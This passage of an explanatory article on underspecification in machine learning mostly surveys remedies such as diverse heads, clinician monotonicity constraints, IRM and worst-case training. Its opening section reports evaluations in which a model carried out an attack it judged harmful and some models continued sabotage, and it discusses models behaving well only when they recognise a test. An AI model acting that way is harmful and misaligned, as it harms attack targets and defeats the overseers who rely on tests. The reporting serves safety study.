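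Telling the model that the target was real did not stop it from attacking. The correction may not have convinced it, since it often concluded in its written reasoning that the target was simulated after all. Or the belief may have made little difference, since the model often agreed that the attack would do harm and then carried it out. AISI favours an explanation it calls motivated reasoning, in which the model reasons towards whatever lets it continue the task. The model's mistakes support this explanation, since it mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse, as The Indian Express reports.

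On either reading, developers cannot assume that the behaviour would disappear in real use. However, this evidence does not show how often it would occur. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Kumari also reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, but all of these replays began from the same point in the transcript.

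A simpler reason that a real situation can look like a test is that the model has been misinformed. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The false information made r′ high in these cases.

The opposite problem, where a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, is harder to rule out. In April 2026, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. A model could score zero because it would not sabotage real work or because it recognised the test. AISI advised caution, partly because models are getting better at recognising evaluations.

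One response is to make tests harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) made the test setting so realistic that models did little better than chance when asked to tell its transcripts from those of real use. For those models and that setting, r and r′ should be nearly equal. Developers would have to repeat the check for each new model, because a more capable model may detect differences that earlier ones could not.

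## Choosing among equally accurate predictors

Suppose two developers use the same pipeline on the earlier photographs of birds in nature and cars in cities, but one wants to recognise the object and the other the background. They will get the same predictor, and its answer for a bird in a street will be wrong for one of them. No training algorithm can help both, so every remedy has to add information that the training data lack, and the right kind of information depends on the failure.

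| Remedy | Failure it can cure | Information it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Train predictors that disagree, then choose one | Underspecification | Inputs from deployment, with labels for a few of them |
| Constrain the predictor | Underspecification, or structural misalignment at some cost in held-out accuracy | Expert knowledge of the task |
| Keep only relations that hold in every environment | Structural misalignment | Training data from settings where the spurious cue varies |
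| Minimise the worst-case risk | Structural misalignment | A causal diagram of what may change |

Training with new seeds sometimes gives the developer a choice of predictors. In the wildlife example, five of the ten copies met the requirement at night, so the developer could deploy one of those. But often every copy relies on the same cue, and the developer has to search deliberately for other members of F*.

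### Building predictors that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several outputs, or heads, each of which acts as a separate predictor. The method needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from deployment, and has three steps:

1. Train every head to predict the training labels.
2. At the same time, push the heads' answers on the deployment inputs towards statistical independence.
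3. Label a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

Steps 1 and 2 minimise a single objective:

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

L is a head's loss on the training data. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the deployment inputs, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The last term keeps a head's label frequencies, p(ŷᵢ), close to the expected ones, p(y), so that the head doesn't give every deployment input the same label. The two λs weight the two penalties.

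Rewarding disagreement directly would not work as well, because a head that follows colour and a head that always gives the opposite answer disagree on every picture but use the same cue. If colour is random in the deployment pictures, these two heads have 1 bit of mutual information, the same as two identical colour heads, while a colour head and a shape head have none. The penalty therefore favours pairing a colour head with a shape head.

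The method needs deployment inputs in which the cues don't always occur together. If every X-ray of a collapsed lung at the new hospital also shows a chest tube, the training objective doesn't push one head to detect tubes and another to detect the lung. The method also doesn't suit structural misalignment. If colour is right for 90% of training pictures and shape for 75%, a head that follows shape has a much higher training loss, so the first term penalises it. Lee and colleagues say not to expect diverse heads when only one function can fit the training data well.

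Teney and colleagues enforce differences in another way. Their method compares the models' input gradients, ∇f, which describe how a model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. For M models, the objective adds up the following over the training examples:

(1/M) Σₘ L(fₘ) + (λ₁/M²) Σₘ,ₙ cos²(∇fₘ, ∇fₙ) + (λ₂/M) Σₘ ‖proj(∇fₘ) − ∇fₘ‖²

The squared cosine between two models' input gradients is 1 if the models respond to the same change in the picture and 0 if they respond to perpendicular changes. For tiny random changes to the picture, the mutual information between the models' outputs is −½ ln(1 − cos²), so the outputs are independent when the gradients are perpendicular. This measure resembles the penalty that Lee and colleagues use, but it applies around each training picture instead of across the deployment inputs.

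The third term is needed because a picture has thousands of pixels and so has many perpendicular directions, most of which match no realistic change. Without this term, the models satisfied the second term by each relying on a few isolated pixels. The function "proj" keeps only the part of a gradient that lies along realistic variation, which the researchers estimate from unlabelled pictures.

In the four-tile experiment described earlier, the best models out of 1,024 trained with the independence penalty alone averaged 71.9% accuracy across the four tiles. With the third term, 8 models were enough to reach 76.2%, and fine-tuning raised this to 84.8%. Teney and colleagues then trained new models on only the parts of the pictures that the most useful models had relied on, which raised the average to 85.4%. This nearly matched the 85.5% average of networks trained on data where only the relevant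 tile was informative.

### Choosing with a few labels

Choosing between finished predictors takes far fewer labels than training one. In the colour-and-shape example where each cue is right for 90% of training pictures, the two rules conflict on 82% of deployment pictures. Shape is right in 98.8% of these conflicts, so labelling one of them would almost always identify the better rule. If the better rule were right in only 60% of conflicts, a developer would need to label about 65 of them to choose it with 95% confidence.

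Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, altering the training set so that every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They scored each method by its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. With 16 labels to choose between two heads, their method scored 82.4%. With 4 labels, it still did better than two methods that used 128 labels for training. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, its accuracy at a new hospital was 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

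The method did less well on photographs of celebrities, where the spurious cue only partly predicted the label. It scored 55.0% in the worst group, while a competing method scored 81.1%. The competing method's settings were tuned with labels that identified the groups, and without those labels its score fell to 40.6%.

The results from Teney and colleagues assume that a developer always picks the best model in the set, so the accuracy they report may be higher than a developer would get. This assumption seems reasonable for the tissue images, because accuracy on a labelled 1% of the new hospitals' images (fewer than 1,000) had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. But the classifiers that did best on one set of unfamiliar hospitals were typically not the best on another, so doing best on one hospital's labelled images is weak evidence that a classifier will do best at the next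 hospital.

### Constraints from clinicians

Experts can sometimes rule out predictors without any data from deployment. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. The data included 23 features for each of 85,432 patients in a US cancer registry. Of these patients, 74.9% survived the ten years. The models used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

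The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. Where most of them agreed on a direction, the researchers discussed the feature further with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine features that should only ever lower the predicted chance of survival:

- age and the score for other illnesses
- four measures of the cancer's stage
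- the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood
- two Gleason grades, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look

To check a model against these expectations, they set one feature to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. A model trained on 68,345 patients failed the check because its predicted survival sometimes rose with tumour stage, PSA or the secondary Gleason grade, even at values that were common in the data.

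The researchers then trained a second model with the nine expectations as monotonicity constraints. XGBoost enforces each constraint as it builds trees by rejecting any split that would predict better survival for patients with the higher value. The constrained model met the clinicians' expectations, and both models had an AUC of 0.77.

Vallon and colleagues varied the degree of underspecification by changing the amount of training data, reasoning that more rules fit a smaller dataset. They used 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, and trained both kinds of model on 300 random samples of each size. The constrained models were more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, and the two kinds were about equally accurate with 300 or more. Their predictions for individual patients differed most with the smallest samples. The difference shrank with more data but levelled off above zero.

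Sample size is a rough proxy for underspecification, because small samples also cause overfitting, and the constraints may have helped at 100 and 200 patients by reducing overfitting. The lasting difference between equally accurate models is better evidence of underspecification. So is the fact that the constraints did not reduce accuracy, just as removing the timestamps did not reduce the accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' kidney model.

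When the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could only rise with age or tumour stage, the models did significantly worse at every sample size. The data therefore ruled out the opposite of what the clinicians expected, but not the irregular curves that the unconstrained model had learned. The constrained model meets the clinicians' requirement, but the study did not test the models at new hospitals, so it does not show that this model would predict better there.

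When a constraint corrects a structural misalignment, as in the repair of the pneumonia model's asthma score, the developer has to accept some loss of held-out accuracy.

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could choose between finished models. Six clinicians saw charts of the five features that mattered most to each model's prediction for a patient, without knowing how the models differed. Over 216 patients, they preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, which was no better than chance (the margin of error includes 50%), even though the researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models with large differences. The clinicians were somewhat more likely to prefer the constrained model when the two explanations differed more (p = 0.031), which the researchers take as first evidence that such feedback could guide training. In this study, experts were more useful for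 stating requirements in advance than for judging models from charts.

### Averaging instead of choosing

A developer with several equally accurate predictors might prefer to average them. Whether this helps depends on how similar their errors are. If N predictors each have a mean squared error v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average has a mean squared error of

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

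Averaging ten predictors with unrelated errors cuts the error to 0.1v, but if ρ is 0.9, the error is still 0.91v. Averaging could therefore work well for the random-feature models, whose errors were nearly unrelated, but it helps little when every copy has learned the same cue.

Even when the predictors differ, their average can be much worse than the best of them. With the bed scale broken, the average of the three dose programs is 70 mg, half the right dose, while the program that ignores the bed scale gives the right dose. Averaging is still better than picking a program at random, with a mean squared error of 4,900 instead of 8,167.

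On the altered bird photographs, an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% in the worst group. Using labels to choose the better of the two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, so Lee and colleagues needed both the disagreement penalty and the labels to reach 82.4%. Teney and colleagues also found that ordinary ensembles failed completely on the four-tile pictures. But when the task was to answer questions about photographs, a simple ensemble of their diversified models did slightly better than an ensemble of standard ones.

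### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

None of these methods solves structural misalignment, because the predictor a developer needs is not in F*. One remedy is to collect training data from several environments, such as hospitals, and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the best-known method of this kind. It searches for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

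Suppose shape is right for 75% of pictures at two hospitals, while colour is right for 90% at one and 80% at the other. If a developer pools equal numbers of pictures, colour is right for 85% and still wins. But a picture whose colour indicates disease has a 90% chance of showing disease at one hospital and an 80% chance at the other. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this kind of instability with an invariance gap. For features V and environments e and e′, it is

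gap(V) = max over e ≠ e′ of E[KL(P_e(Y | V) ‖ P_e′(Y | V))]

In the example, the gap is about 0.044 for colour and zero for shape, so the developer should keep shape. This lowers accuracy on the pooled data by 10 points but protects the predictor if the relationship between colour and the label reverses in deployment.

The comparison cannot distinguish a spurious cue from a good one if the spurious cue is equally reliable in every training environment. If colour had been right for 90% of pictures at both hospitals, its gap would also be zero, and the comparison would give no reason to reject it.

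### What causal assumptions can guarantee

A small gap across the training environments does not guarantee a low risk in the next one. For a guarantee, developers have to state what could change. In the approach that Jalaldoust and colleagues call partial transportability, they draw a causal diagram, with arrows showing which variables influence which, and mark each variable whose mechanism might differ in deployment. The method then calculates

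max over M of E_M[loss(f(X), Y)]

where M ranges over all deployment settings that agree with the diagram and the training data. Mechanisms without a mark have to stay the same, while marked ones can change in any way. The result is the highest risk that predictor f could have in deployment under those assumptions.

In the earlier example with ten causes of the label, the rule that uses the unstable cue could go from 49% error to 90% in another deployment setting that fits the same assumptions.

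Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the calculation to train predictors. Their algorithm finds the worst setting for the current predictor, generates data from that setting, and retrains the predictor to minimise its highest risk over all the settings found so far. It repeats these steps until the worst-case risk stops increasing. In the ten-cause example, the algorithm found the rule based on the stable effect of the label, which has a worst-case error of 5%.

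The experiment compared the algorithm with other methods on coloured digits, where colour matched the label for 90% of pictures in one training environment and 80% in the other.

| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 95% |
| Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst training group | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Training against worst-case settings | 25% |

Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the first three methods offered no useful protection in the worst case. The last method did as well as a classifier trained on grey pictures, which is the best possible result here. But the comparison favours it, as Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, because only this method received the causal diagram, which marked colour as something that might change.

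The guarantee depends on the diagram being correct, and it holds exactly only with unlimited data. To protect the pneumonia model, someone would have had to indicate that the care asthmatics receive could change, and anyone who knew to do that would already have understood the main problem.

### When a spurious cue can be removed

Zhou and colleagues ask when removing a spurious cue is possible at all. They assume that the features and the label follow a linear model with normally distributed noise, and that a spurious feature's link to the label varies between environments. If the link is the same everywhere, no amount of data can identify the right features. If it varies by an amount γ, in enough different directions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

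k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

Here d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of those dimensions that carry the stable relation, and |E| is the number of environments. The data needed from each environment halves if the number of environments doubles, and quadruples if the difference between environments halves. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

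Even with enough data, finding the stable feature may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find it from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could. The claim about fast algorithms depends on the unproven assumption that a related search problem has no fast solution. The result is also limited to these constructed cases, and Zhou and colleagues list several conditions under which fast methods work, such as when only a few features carry the stable relation. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times less data than the best fast method.

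In experiments on real pictures, changing the data did more than changing the method. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset and method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, standard training | 54% | 76% |
| Coloured digits, IRM | 61% | 84% |
| Birds, standard training | 68% | 84% |
| Birds, IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Birds, group DRO | 79% | 87% |

The bird results overstate the value of diversity, because the "high diversity" version also removed the bias that the environments had shared, and removing it would help any method. IRM's 7-point advantage on the low-diversity digits is also puzzling, because the environments there did not differ in how colour related to the label, so in theory IRM had nothing to use. Part of its benefit probably comes from something other than invariance.

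### Repairs that vary with the seed

Another kind of repair uses the exceptions already in the training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model proposes simple patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes each as a short piece of code. The method keeps a pattern only if it correlates with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and checks whether the classifier becomes less confident in the label that the pattern correlates with.

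For BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, 9 of 10 patterns passed this last check, including the word overlap that the HANS stress test targets. The pattern that failed had the strongest association with a label, but only 27 edited examples tested it, which is too few to conclude that BERT ignored it.

The most successful method on HANS trains BERT alongside a small model that receives only the patterns, so BERT gains less from learning them itself. The method also gives extra weight to examples with rare combinations of pattern and label. Average accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4%, little better than guessing, to 65.0%, while accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points. This small drop suggests that BERT's poor accuracy on HANS was mostly due to underspecification.

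However, the standard deviation across the three repaired copies was 4.4 points, so the best and worst must have differed by about 8 to 11 points. That is not much less than the average gain of 12.6. With another repair, the standard deviation was 0.15 points on ordinary pairs and 2.9 on HANS. These repairs changed the average but did not determine which rule a particular copy would learn.

The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the repair. RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT but with more extensive pretraining, scored 74.5% on HANS without repair. But in detecting toxic comments, unrepaired RoBERTa scored lower than BERT in the worst group (55.7% against 59.0%), and the repair that worked best on HANS was not the best on that task.
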